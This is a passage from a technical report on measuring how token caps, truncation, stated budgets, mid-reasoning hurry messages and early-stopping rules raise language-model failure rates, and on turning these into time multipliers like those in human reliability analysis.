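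For short answers, a tight limit on answer length largely prevents leakage. For programs and proofs, a limit low enough to stop the extra reasoning might also cut off the solution, so answers would go missing as they do under a hard cap. In that case, the analyst should count every token after the cut and report accuracy against the total.

### Cuts at a fraction of the trace

Han, Huang and colleagues published a simpler truncation test in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* in September 2025. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, where its full traces averaged about 2,391 tokens. They then kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each trace and added a sentence, worded as if the model had written it, saying that it had enough information to give the final answer.

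| Share of the trace kept | Originally correct answers that stayed correct |
|---|---|
| 75% | Over 90% |
| 50% | About three quarters |
| 25% | Nearly half |

Han and colleagues describe the result at 75% as "almost no accuracy loss". That description may be fair for a developer who wants to save tokens, but the figure is consistent with losing almost one correct answer in ten. For a model that fails on 5% of questions, losing even 5% of its correct answers would nearly double the failure rate.

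The percentages also leave out answers that were wrong after the full trace but right after a cut, which became more common as Han and colleagues removed more of the trace. An analyst who wants a failure rate needs the net figure, which includes these corrections. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 problems right, keeps 90% of those after a cut and corrects 2 of the other 10. It now has $81 + 2 = 83$ right, so accuracy has fallen by 7 points, not 9.

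SPAR-H's "barely adequate" level has a ratio of two thirds, and two thirds of the trace lies between the 50% and 75% cuts. If the share of correct answers that survive rises steadily between those cuts, the model would lose between a tenth and a quarter of its correct answers when cut at two thirds.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forces an answer after every step, as Zhai and colleagues did. It keeps all the answers in order, so the analyst can see when the answer changes and whether it changes back.

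### Why fractional and fixed cuts give different results

Cutting each trace at half its length and cutting every trace at 1,500 tokens can remove similar amounts of text on average but affect different questions. Suppose two traces have natural lengths of 600 and 6,000 tokens. Cutting each in half allows 300 and 3,000 tokens, an average of 1,650. A fixed budget of 1,650 tokens has the same average allowance but leaves the first trace whole and keeps only 28% of the second.

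In general, for a question $q$ with natural length $L(q)$, the share of the trace that survives is

$$\text{share kept} = \begin{cases} f & \text{for a cut at the fraction } f,\\ \min\bigl(1,\, b/L(q)\bigr) & \text{for a fixed budget of } b \text{ tokens.}\end{cases}$$

A fixed budget affects almost only the long traces, which tend to come from harder questions. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains that because problems need solutions of different lengths, each reduction in the limit turns more correct answers into wrong ones.

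A fractional cut puts the same relative pressure on every question. It also requires the full length of the trace, which is unavailable in a working system until the model has finished writing. Wang and colleagues used both kinds of cut but treated the fractional ones only as a diagnostic.

An analyst can use a fixed budget to measure how often a system with that setting will fail on a particular mix of questions, and a fractional cut to measure how the model performs with only part of the reasoning it would normally use. The fractional cut is closer to SPAR-H's ratio of available to required time.

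The match is still imperfect because SPAR-H uses the average time that a task requires, while a fractional cut uses the length of one particular run. If a model spends 3,000 tokens on a wrong approach, the longer trace gives it a larger allowance. A closer equivalent would be to run each question several times and use two thirds of the mean length as a fixed budget for new runs on the same question.

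### Whether the late reasoning is redundant

Han and colleagues conclude that the essential information accumulates early and that later steps contribute little to correctness. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that removing 67.4% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by only 8.6%. This loss is much smaller than Han and colleagues found with a quarter of the trace, perhaps partly because the cuts came at selected turning points in the reasoning instead of at a fixed fraction. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites earlier findings that cutting a trace short often left the answer unchanged, particularly in larger models, and that models settled on their answers to easy problems well before the visible reasoning ended.

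There is also evidence of redundancy on harder problems. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports forced answers at regular points in the traces of Qwen3.5-9B on a hard set. The traces averaged 16,057 tokens, and the answer reached its final value after an average of 7,379, so the remaining 54% of the reasoning didn't change it. A version of the model trained to be concise wrote about half as much as the original after that point but only 14% less before it, as we would expect if most of the excess came late.

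However, these figures don't show that a small budget would be enough. The average of 7,379 tokens is almost five times the 1,500-token budget at which Wang and colleagues' models lost 15 points on GPQA-Diamond. Even if more than half of a trace is redundant, the rest can be far longer than the budget. A cut at the average would also damage the questions on which the answer settled much later.

*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that on AIME, a length limit of 10,000 to 12,000 words worked well, and the 12,000-word limit did better than no limit. Accuracy collapsed at 5,000 words, and especially at 2,000. This is indirect evidence about forced answers, because the test applied the length rule to completed traces. But it fits the results on GPQA-Diamond and the hard SuperGPQA questions, where the models needed to reason well past the point where they had finished easier questions.

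The case for redundancy is therefore strong for the last part of a long trace and for questions the model finds easy, but it gives little reason to expect a tight fixed budget to be safe on hard questions. It also relies on hindsight, because a final check can be seen to have changed nothing only after the trace is complete, when it is too late to stop early. Stopping rules are designed to detect redundancy from signals during the run. Wang and colleagues' best combination of rules and budgets saved 71.3% of the computation for an average loss of 0.58 points, but the loss on GPQA-Diamond was 2.59 points.

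Redundancy can also change between versions of a model. *It's Not That Simple* found that truncation harms models with short reasoning more, because less of their output is redundant. If a developer replaces a verbose model with a concise one, cutting the trace off halfway may therefore do more harm, even though more runs will finish within a fixed budget.

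## Measuring models told or trained to be brief

A model given information about its limit can plan for it, but it can also stop long before it has to. The information can come from an instruction before the model starts, a message partway through its reasoning, or training that rewards short traces. Users of commercial models can also choose an effort setting, which raises or lowers the amount of reasoning without specifying a number of tokens.

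### A budget stated in the prompt

Prompts that ask for a terse style, like those Lee and colleagues used to estimate token complexity, can greatly shorten a model's output. Asking for a specific number of tokens seems to work less well. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B for 256 tokens of reasoning, it produced 433 on average, 69% more. Models overshot small budgets and undershot large ones, and accuracy was flat across budgets. These results are weak evidence of how a model performs with too few tokens, because the model used about as many as the problems needed anyway.

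In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of announcing a token budget without changing the real limit. They placed a sentence stating a budget of 4,000 or 16,000 tokens at the start of the model's reasoning, while the software allowed about 64,000. They compared the ordinary Qwen3.5-4B with versions they had trained with the same sentence in place, using questions from two years of AIME.

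| Model | Budget stated | Mean tokens, without and with the statement | Accuracy, without and with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,000 | 27,300 and 23,400 | 76.1% and 76.1% |
| Ordinary | 16,000 | 27,300 and 23,400 | 76.1% and 77.2% |
| Trained with the 4,000 statement | 4,000 | 5,600 and 2,500 | 52.2% and 38.3% |
| Trained with the 16,000 statement | 16,000 | 10,600 and 9,300 | 65.0% and 59.4% |

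The ordinary model wrote equally long traces for both budgets, so mentioning a budget seems to have had a slight effect and the number itself no effect. For the model trained with the 4,000-token statement, average trace length fell to well below the stated budget, and accuracy dropped by 14 points.

That loss looks like the effect of hurry, but the software may also have cut the trained models off at the stated budget. One sentence in the paper suggests it did, although the paper elsewhere gives the same 64,000-token cap for every condition. If the software did cut them off, some of the 14 points come from lost tokens and not from the announcement. The smaller loss at 16,000 tokens could also be chance, since two years of AIME contain only 60 problems.

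### A message to hurry up

Wu and colleagues also tested what they call a soft interrupt, which, unlike their hard interruptions, did not force an immediate answer. They stopped the traces at the same points, from 10% to 90% of the full length, and added a few sentences in the model's own voice to the effect that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible and the model would finish promptly. The model could then continue reasoning up to its usual limit.

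Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B generally wrote less after the message, while Magistral-Small-1.2 changed little. When the message came 90% of the way through the trace, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they discussed the request.

Accuracy stayed close to its usual level on grade-school problems and MATH-500 but fell by up to 30% on AIME and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. Wu and colleagues trace much of this loss to a behavior they call panic, in which the model abandons its reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer. They count a run as panic if the model closes its reasoning after using less than 1% of the context it has left, which is fewer than 1,000 tokens when 100,000 remain.

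In one example, GPT-OSS had to find the chance that a lottery player won the grand prize, given that she had won some prize. Before the message, it had correctly counted 115 winning draws and was checking the count by a second method. After the message, it wrote that it had everything it needed and began its answer. It repeated the count of 115 but simplified the final fraction to 1/105 instead of 1/115. It did have the information it needed, so the error came from careless work on the last step.

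The paper attributes over 90% of the new errors to panic in a summary of runs interrupted at 30%, and up to 80% of the performance loss in its main text. These figures may measure different things, because some answers change from wrong to right and offset part of the new errors. Neither figure shows that panic caused all the errors attributed to it, since a model that samples its words at random will get some questions wrong on a second attempt even without a message.

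Panic was most common when the message came early in the trace. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME, the rate was 27.2% at 10% of the trace, 30.5% at 30%, 18.8% at 50% and 4.6% at 90%. On LiveCodeBench, the rate never exceeded 8.3%. In this family, the larger model had the higher rate, at 52.8% for GPT-OSS-120B compared with about 31% for the 20B model. Three sizes of Qwen3 showed no clear trend.

The exact threshold matters little for GPT-OSS-20B. Moving it from 0.5% to 2% changed the AIME rates by less than one percentage point, and the 1% rule matched human labels on 90% of 50 runs. A more serious weakness is that the rule doesn't account for how much reasoning the run still needed, so a model that was about to finish anyway can count as panicking.

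Wu and colleagues repeated the test on AIME with Qwen3-8B using Chain of Draft, which prompts the model to write terse notes. When the message to hurry came 30% of the way through the trace, the panic rate was 13.1%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary reasoning. Terse traces need fewer tokens to finish, so more of them may fall under the threshold simply because they are short. But accuracy also fell further with Chain of Draft, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In this test, concise reasoning didn't protect the model against a request to hurry.

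### Training a model to meet a length

Training can make a stated length effective. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added "Think for $n$ tokens" to each training question, with $n$ chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For a response of $n_y$ tokens, the score was

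$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,|n - n_y|,$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the target is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer that takes 2,000 scores $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, while a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 scores 0. A correct answer has to miss the target by more than 3,333 tokens before it scores worse than that, so correctness nearly always comes first.

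A second version, L1-Max, treats $n$ as a maximum:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \text{clip}\bigl(\alpha(n - n_y) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\bigr).$$

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the score changes with length. A correct answer scores 0.5 if it is exactly at the limit, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. A wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length.

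With 512 or 1,024 tokens, both versions scored 20 to 25 points higher than their base model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, did with budget forcing. Average lengths were within about 3% of the target on mathematics and within 20% to 40% on other kinds of task. These errors compare the average length with the target, so long and short runs can cancel out. An analyst who needs to know how often a run will exceed 1,024 tokens has to look at the individual lengths.

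Terms associated with checking and self-correction were also about half as frequent in 512-token outputs as in 4,096-token ones. This resembles an operator skipping checks when time is short.

Xu and colleagues trained the same base model without telling it a token limit. During training, their software stopped the reasoning after 1,000 tokens and allowed up to 1,000 more for the answer, so the model learned from being repeatedly interrupted. They tested it on AIME 2024 with several budgets. They also had one of the two models reason and the other answer.

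| Tokens for reasoning and answer | Untrained model | Trained model reasons, untrained answers | Untrained model reasons, trained answers | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 1,000 | 2.1% | 3.5% | 10.8% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.9% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 12.5% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| 3,000 and 1,000 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 26.4% | 27.9% |

At the tightest budget, a trained answering step alone accounts for 8.7 of the 11.4 points gained. An answer of up to 1,000 tokens has room for more reasoning, and answers on AIME became slightly longer as the reasoning budget shrank. The model may have learned to finish its work in the answer, the leakage that Wu and colleagues observed. The comparison is still fair because both models had the same answer limit.

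The training lowered accuracy when the model had no tight limit. On AIME 2024, the original model scored 41.0%, compared with 35.0% for Xu and colleagues' version, 27.1% for L1-Max and 24.2% for the version of L1 that aims for an exact length.

### Accuracy lost at larger budgets

Zavidnyi and colleagues, of JetBrains Research, studied this drawback in November 2026 and called it budget internalization. Developers usually cap responses during reinforcement learning only to save computation. In the standard setup they examined, a correct answer finished within the cap scores 1, and any other response scores 0. The prompt doesn't mention the cap, but the model learns to keep its responses short.

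The next table gives AIME accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B before and after training with an 8,000-token cap. The forced answers come from separate runs and had up to 120 extra tokens.

| Budget (thousands of tokens) | Untrained, hard cap | Untrained, forced answer | Trained, hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% | 9.4% | 22.7% |
| 8 | 9.2% | 21.7% | 50.4% |
| 16 | 34.2% | 45.6% | 56.5% |
| 32 | 65.4% | 69.4% | 56.5% |
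| 64 | 78.8% | 79.4% | 56.5% |

At 8,000 tokens, the trained model scores 41 points more than the untrained one under a hard cap and 29 points more than the untrained one with forced answers, so its advantage doesn't come only from finishing in time. At 64,000 tokens, it scores 22 points less than the untrained model and uses few of the extra tokens. Across three training runs with this cap, responses averaged 6,200 tokens, compared with 27,300 for the untrained model. Zavidnyi and colleagues also added "Wait" up to four times to the traces of a version trained with a 4,000-token cap. With 64,000 tokens available, this used about 2,600 more tokens per problem and left AIME accuracy unchanged.

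The damage was much smaller on tasks where the untrained model seems to reason more than it needs. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the models trained at 8,000 lost 2.2 points on GPQA-Diamond and 1.0 on LiveCodeBench, while their average length fell by 59% and 78% respectively.

The loss seems to come from how training treats unfinished reasoning. Training the model on its own correct traces that had ended naturally within about 4,000 tokens raised its accuracy at the largest budget by 4.3 points, but did not improve it at 8,000 tokens. Training on longer traces that were cut at about 4,000 tokens and completed with a forced answer lowered accuracy at the largest budget by 38.4 points.

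Other papers from 2026 also report trade-offs. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) penalized models for reasoning beyond a set length. A 512-token budget roughly halved the length of the traces and gave 52.9% accuracy on pairs of test questions. Without the penalty, accuracy rose to 61.7%, but about a third of the traces were unfinished after 4,096 tokens. *LACONIC* (2026) kept a model's average output length near targets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and matched or beat earlier length-control methods with fewer tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped six models at between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens and found that those with more concise reasoning tended to lose less accuracy.

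An analyst can easily mistake this kind of robustness for an improvement. The trained model in the table fails on 49.6% of problems at 8,000 tokens and 43.5% at 64,000, a gap of about 6 points. The untrained model fails on 90.8% and 21.2%. The trained model does far better at 8,000 tokens, but its gap is small partly because it fails more often than the untrained model at 64,000. The failure rates themselves belong in the results, along with the untrained model's where available.

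### Effort settings in commercial models

An effort setting is the usual way to ask a commercial model for less reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 and since succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra, has five named effort levels. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the model's results at each level on an index that combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

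| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index (millions) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

Low effort used 19% as many tokens as maximum effort and scored 14 points lower. High effort used 47% as many and scored only 2 points lower. This resembles the forced-answer results, where the first tokens also added the most accuracy. However, the score is a combined index rather than a success rate, so an analyst can't subtract it from 100 to get a failure rate.

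On these tests, models consistently used more tokens at higher settings. But the setting doesn't fix how many tokens a model uses on a particular question, and different models can use very different amounts at the same setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used 27,000 output tokens per task, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, also at maximum effort, used 78,000 and got the same index score.

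Lower effort doesn't always make a long job cheaper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which the model plays unfamiliar games over many turns and has to work out the goal for itself. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 62.7% at maximum effort, for a total cost of about $26,000, and 17.5% at low effort, for about $38,000. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2% and cost almost $50,000. The lower settings probably cost more because less reasoning per turn led to more turns.

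In a second setup, which preserved the model's reasoning between turns, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across all effort settings. How the software handled past reasoning therefore affected scores more than the effort level did. An analyst who tests an effort setting should record the tokens used per question and per completed job, and the share of runs that reach any cap. The setting's label should be used only to name the condition.

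### Lacking time and being hurried

IDHEAS-ECA separates running out of time ($P_t$) from making mistakes despite having enough time, for example by hurrying ($P_c$). This distinction is useful for language models too. A run that hits a hard cap belongs with $P_t$. In the experiments with soft interrupts, the models sometimes made new mistakes with plenty of tokens left, so those failures are closer to $P_c$. An analyst who counted only the runs that exceeded a cap would miss them.

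These experiments provide no evidence that the model felt anything like the stress that the word "panic" suggests. Panic is defined here by the number of tokens after a message, which doesn't measure stress. The model may simply have followed its instructions too literally. The instructions at the start told it to answer as soon as possible after a request, and the inserted text, written in the model's own voice, promised to do so without delay. Ending the reasoning at once is a plausible continuation of that text.

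The analyst therefore has no reason to apply SPAR-H's stress multiplier to a model's failure rate measured with the message in place. That rate already includes any effect of the message, so the multiplier would count it twice.

### The same budget with and without the announcement

An analyst can separate the effect of losing tokens from that of announcing a limit by varying the two independently. The same model answers the same questions under all four combinations, with identical settings and scoring.

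| | Generous real limit | Tight real limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt doesn't mention a limit | Usual failure rate | Failure rate with fewer tokens |
| Prompt states the tight limit | Failure rate with the announcement alone | Failure rate with fewer tokens and the announcement |

Comparing the two cells in the left column gives the effect of the announcement when the model has enough tokens. This effect is the nearest equivalent to hurry, and Zavidnyi and colleagues designed their test with stated budgets to measure it. Comparing the cells in the right column shows whether the announcement helps when the limit is real, for example by leading the model to skip checks and finish in time. The same announcement can harm a model that has enough tokens and help one that doesn't. The generous limit has to be high enough that almost no run reaches it, or the left column will include some failures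 from running out of tokens.

To measure the effect of a message sent partway through reasoning, the analyst should save the unfinished trace and continue it several times with the message and several times without. A third set of continuations, with a neutral sentence of similar length in place of the message, would separate the effect of the request to hurry from the effect of the interruption. The analyst can also apply the panic rule to the runs without the message. If 10% of those also end within 1% of the remaining context, a panic rate of 13% with the message is much less striking.

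The comparison should be made question by question, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. Suppose each of 200 questions gets one run with the announcement and one without (the figures are invented). The announcement turns 20 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, a net loss of 12, or 6 percentage points. The standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{20 + 8 - 12^2/200}}{200} \approx 0.026,$$

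so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. That is enough to suggest that the announcement does some harm but not to say how much, and halving the width of the interval would take about 800 questions.

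## Letting the model stop early

Unlike a cap, early exit is meant to end the reasoning only when continuing wouldn't improve the answer. A model that stops early with the right answer had enough tokens, just as a crew that correctly diagnoses a fault in 10 minutes had enough time. An early stop resembles a shortage of time only when the model gives a wrong answer that it would have corrected by continuing. An analyst therefore has to separate these errors from those the model would have made anyway.

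### Signals that the reasoning is finished

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a general procedure. The model reasons until it reaches a checkpoint, such as a fixed number of tokens. The software then computes a signal of whether the reasoning so far is enough. If the signal passes a threshold, the software closes the reasoning and the model answers. Otherwise the model continues reasoning.

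One common signal to stop is a stable answer. At each checkpoint, the software copies the unfinished trace and makes the model give a short trial answer from the copy, while the original reasoning continues. The software stops the reasoning once the last few trial answers agree.

Confidence can justify a stop after a single trial answer. The model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, take the lowest probability among the answer's tokens as its certainty:

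$$c = \min_i\, p(t_i).$$

The certainty of an answer is the lowest probability among its tokens, so if three answer tokens have probabilities of 0.999, 0.98 and 0.70, the certainty is 0.70. An average would be higher, but one wrong digit makes a numerical answer wrong. The software checks the certainty every 1,000 tokens and stops the reasoning when it reaches a threshold. The experiments used thresholds from 0.96 to 0.99. An older method called DEER checks at words such as "Wait" and uses the geometric mean of the probabilities.

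A separate model can also judge the partial trace. In the truncated-reasoning study by Wang and colleagues, the decision model Jev read roughly the last 1,000 tokens at every 500-token checkpoint. It picked an option and gave two scores, one for whether the reasoning had settled on an answer and one for whether more reasoning might change it. One rule stopped the run when the first score was high and the second low. Another required Jev to be confident and pick the same option twice in a row. Jev's choice then became the final answer.

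Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, instead trained a small reader on the internal state of the reasoning model. A typed decision is a choice from a supplied list, given without an explanation. The reader assigns a probability $p_j$ to each of $K$ options, and the software computes

$$q = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log K}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is largest when the reader gives all the options equal probability, so $q$ is 0 in that case and 1 when the reader puts all the probability on one option. The main version of the system stops at $q \ge 0.70$. With four options, this requires a leading probability slightly over 0.9 if the other three are equally likely.

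### Evidence that stopping can cost very little

Zheng and Chen tested their system on 768 questions, with 256 each from ProofWriter (deduction from stated facts), LogiQA 2.0 (reasoning about a passage) and ARC-Challenge (science). The model, Qwen3.5-4B, could use at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The system answered 191 questions without reasoning and began to reason on the other 577.

They then ran the same system with early stopping turned off. Stopping early reduced the mean time per question by 34%, from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds, and the number of correct answers from 654 to 652. The comparison isolates the effect of stopping early, because each of the 369 stopped traces matched the beginning of its uninterrupted counterpart token for token, and the other 399 traces were identical in both conditions.

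Of the 369 stopped runs, 25 gave a wrong answer. When the reasoning continued, 23 of these stayed wrong and 2 became right. The software had stopped those two runs, both on science questions, after 104 and 237 tokens; without early stopping, they lasted 1,024 and 972 tokens.

The adaptive policy that saved 71.3% of the cost and lost 0.58 points is weaker evidence, because it combined a stopping rule with a token budget chosen for each model and test. Wang and colleagues found that a tuned budget alone saved 63.3% and lost 0.13 points. In the combined policy, the rule stopped only 27.3% of the runs, while 37.9% reached the budget and 34.7% finished on their own. On MMLU-Pro, the chosen budget was always 500 tokens, so runs ended before the stopping rule's first check.

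The stopping rule had more effect on GPQA-Diamond, where it increased the loss from 1.35 to 2.59 points with the same budgets. Because Jev chose the answers at the stops and cuts, these figures reflect both models' performance, not the reasoning model's alone.

Certainty-guided stopping also lowered accuracy only slightly, although it shortened the reasoning less. Nogueira and colleagues generated traces of up to 32,000 tokens for the 30 problems of AIME 2025, using 64 random seeds, and applied the stopping rule to the traces afterwards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B averaged 14.31 correct answers without early stopping. With a certainty threshold of 0.99, it averaged 13.98 and used 1,063 fewer tokens per problem. With a threshold of 0.96, it averaged 13.41 and used 1,760 fewer.

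For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the average fell from 22.17 to 21.89. The drop was the same at every threshold, probably because the model's certainty scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1. The loss was small but consistent. With early stopping, 18 of the model's runs through the test scored worse than the full-budget runs and none scored better.

A system can also use the same certainty score to decide when to withhold an answer. The published scores imply that withholding uncertain answers reduced Phi-4-reasoning-plus's wrong answers from 7.8 to 4.1 out of 30, and its right answers by 0.8. For the DeepSeek model, wrong answers fell only from 15.7 to 14.8. Withheld answers count as missing, so this helps only if someone or something else can answer the question.

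### Stable answers that later change

Agreement between trial answers is a much less reliable signal. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) generated full traces from two models on three sets of mathematics problems, then obtained trial answers from the saved text. Because the traces were already complete, they could compare each point where a rule would have stopped the model with what the model went on to do.

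The next table shows how often the answer at a stop differed from the final answer. These rules required unanimous agreement, spaced trial answers 128 tokens apart, and allowed no stop before 512 tokens.

| Matching trial answers required | Stops with an answer that later changed | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
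| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Requiring more agreement helps at first, but the share of changed answers levels off at about 7%, by which point the rule saves little. This happens because the model can repeat a wrong trial answer for much of a trace. On a problem that asked for a cosine, the model gave 0 as its first trial answer and repeated it 27 times, through the first 1,728 tokens of a 3,683-token trace. It later reached the correct value, −24/25. On another problem, which had no answer options, the trial answer was the letter D for more than two thirds of the trace.

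These answers seem to come from the request rather than from any conclusion in the reasoning. Mo and colleagues used two wordings to ask for trial answers from the same unfinished traces. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Trial answers from one trace also share most of their reasoning, so agreement among ten of them is far weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate attempts.

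Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 rules to see whether better settings could solve the problem. The rules varied in the number of recent answers considered, the share that had to agree, the spacing, the minimum length and the filters for hesitant or badly formed answers. The researchers set three standards in advance. The strictest allowed a loss of at most 1 point and required a saving of at least 10%, while the loosest allowed a loss of at most 3.5 points and required a saving of at least 30%. A rule also had to save tokens in most combinations of model, test and random seed.

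No rule met any of the standards on the problems reserved for choosing a rule. Among the rules that lost at most 1 point, the best saved 0.2% of tokens. The smallest loss was 2.7 points among rules that saved 10%, and 11.8 points among those that saved 30%. On the training problems, 478 rules had met the strictest standard, so an analyst who tuned and tested on the same problems would have thought the method worked.

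The size of this failure depends partly on the averaging. Mo and colleagues gave a test with 6 problems the same weight as one with 100. When every problem counts equally, the best rule that loses at most 1 point saves 9.1%, just short of the standard. The tests covered only mathematics with short answers, but other studies found similar failures. In Zheng and Chen's study, a rule that required ten matching answers scored 68.0%, below the 71.0% that their reader scored with no reasoning. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that stopping on agreement lowered average accuracy by 23 to 59 points on three models.

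Agreement can still be useful alongside other evidence. Min and colleagues check for agreement only after a small model has detected that the latest reasoning step repeats earlier ones, and they also require high confidence. Across five models, this cut token use by 26.2% with no loss of average accuracy.

Confidence alone did better than agreement in Mo and colleagues' tests. DEER met all three standards and at one threshold saved 28.2% for a loss of 0.33 points. But its settings may not transfer. When Zheng and Chen used DEER with a threshold of 0.95, it never stopped a run, because no trial answer had a confidence above 0.87. On one of Min and colleagues' models, DEER used 31% more tokens than full reasoning, because the trial answers used more tokens than stopping early saved.

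### Sorting the wrong exits

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the probability that the model's current answer is correct from the probability that its final answer would be correct. Stopping early improves accuracy only when the first probability is higher. An analyst can apply the same comparison to completed tests by recording the answer each stopped run gave and the answer it gives when the same trace is allowed to continue.

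| | Right if reasoning continues | Wrong if reasoning continues |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the stop | No effect | Failure avoided by stopping |
| Wrong at the stop | Failure caused by stopping | Failure either way |

Only the failures caused by stopping belong in a time factor. A failure that happens either way is already part of the model's ordinary failure rate, and counting it again would blame a lack of tokens for a lack of ability. The answers that longer reasoning would have spoiled count in the other direction. If $N$ questions produce $F$ failures without early stopping, and the rule causes $a$ failures and avoids $b$, the odds multiplier is

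$$M = \frac{F + a - b}{N - F - a + b} \bigg/ \frac{F}{N - F}.$$

Both answers should come from the same trace. Zheng and Chen ran the same system twice and got 648 and 652 correct answers, and the two runs differed on 35 questions. That variation would have hidden an effect of two answers. A single continuation may also be right or wrong by luck if the model samples its words at random. Nguyen and colleagues generated eight answers at each stopping point they tested, and found that accuracy sometimes fell later in a trace by more than chance would explain.

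### The multiplier for the 768 questions

Zheng and Chen's counts fill in the table for the 369 stopped runs. The zero for failures avoided is inferred from the totals. Stopping caused 2 failures and the number of correct answers fell by 2, so stopping can't have avoided any failures, assuming the 399 identical traces led to identical answers.

| | Right after continuing | Wrong after continuing | Total |
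|---|---|---|---|
| Right at the stop | 344 | 0 | 344 |
| Wrong at the stop | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| Total | 346 | 23 | 369 |

Without early stopping, the system failed on $768 - 654 = 114$ questions. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0$,

$$M = \frac{116/652}{114/654} \approx 1.02.$$

The paper does not report this multiplier, which is calculated from its published counts. For the stopped runs alone, it is $(25/344)/(23/346)$, or about 1.09. An analyst who blamed early stopping for all 25 wrong exits would compare 116 failures with 91 and get 1.32 for the full set.

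Early stopping reduced mean output from 773 tokens to 516, about two thirds of the uninterrupted length. SPAR-H multiplies the error probability by 10 at that ratio, but the model's failures hardly increased, because the software selected which traces to shorten and when. A crew under time pressure has no such control, so the analyst shouldn't rate a system as having "barely adequate" time just because early exit has made its traces a third shorter.

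Two corrected answers are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% interval for a count of 2 runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, and 7 extra failures would give a multiplier of 1.07. The continued runs were also capped at 1,024 tokens. When every question got reasoning, the same reader scored 85.5% with that cap and 87.1% with 2,048 tokens, so a higher cap might have corrected some of the 23 answers that stayed wrong. Those errors would be due to the cap, which needs its own multiplier.

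A stopping rule that saves a similar share of tokens to Zheng and Chen's can do much more harm. Mo and colleagues' rule, which stops a trace after 12 matching answers, saved 32% of tokens and stopped 2,045 traces that would have finished within their limit. In 216 of these, the answer at the stopping point differed from the answer the full trace gave. Stopping caused 155 failures and avoided 16, and in the other 45 cases both answers were wrong. If 93.3% of the traces would have ended correctly, as Mo and colleagues report, stopping raises failures from about 137 to 276 and multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.2. The models and questions differ from Zheng and Chen's, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

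The balance also depends on what would have happened to runs that hit the cap. When Mo and colleagues included traces that ran out of tokens and counted them as wrong, stopping early avoided 57 failures instead of 16 and still caused 155. Under a hard cap, stopping early can save a correct answer that would otherwise be lost, so the analyst should let comparison runs continue only as far as the real system would let them.

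## Turning measured failures into a time multiplier and comparing it with HRA

A time multiplier for a language model compares how often it fails under a limit with how often it fails on the same questions without one. The multipliers in this section are this report's own calculations from published accuracy figures. In one case, a hard cap at about 69% of a model's usual length raises its odds of failure about tenfold, the same as SPAR-H's multiplier for barely adequate time. Most of the other multipliers are far lower.

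### From failure rates to a multiplier

The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose the baseline. It should be the same model on the same questions, with the same prompt and scoring, and a limit so generous that almost no run reaches it. SPAR-H's base probability of 0.01 describes people and can't stand in for it.
2. Measure the failure rate $p_0$ without the limit and $p_1$ with it. A missing answer counts as a failure if the real system would reject it.
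3. Calculate the plain ratio $R$ and the odds multiplier $M$.
4. Put an interval around $M$.
5. Divide the budget by the tokens the task requires, and find the HRA level with the same ratio.

For the third step,

$$R = \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad M = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)} = R \times \frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}.$$

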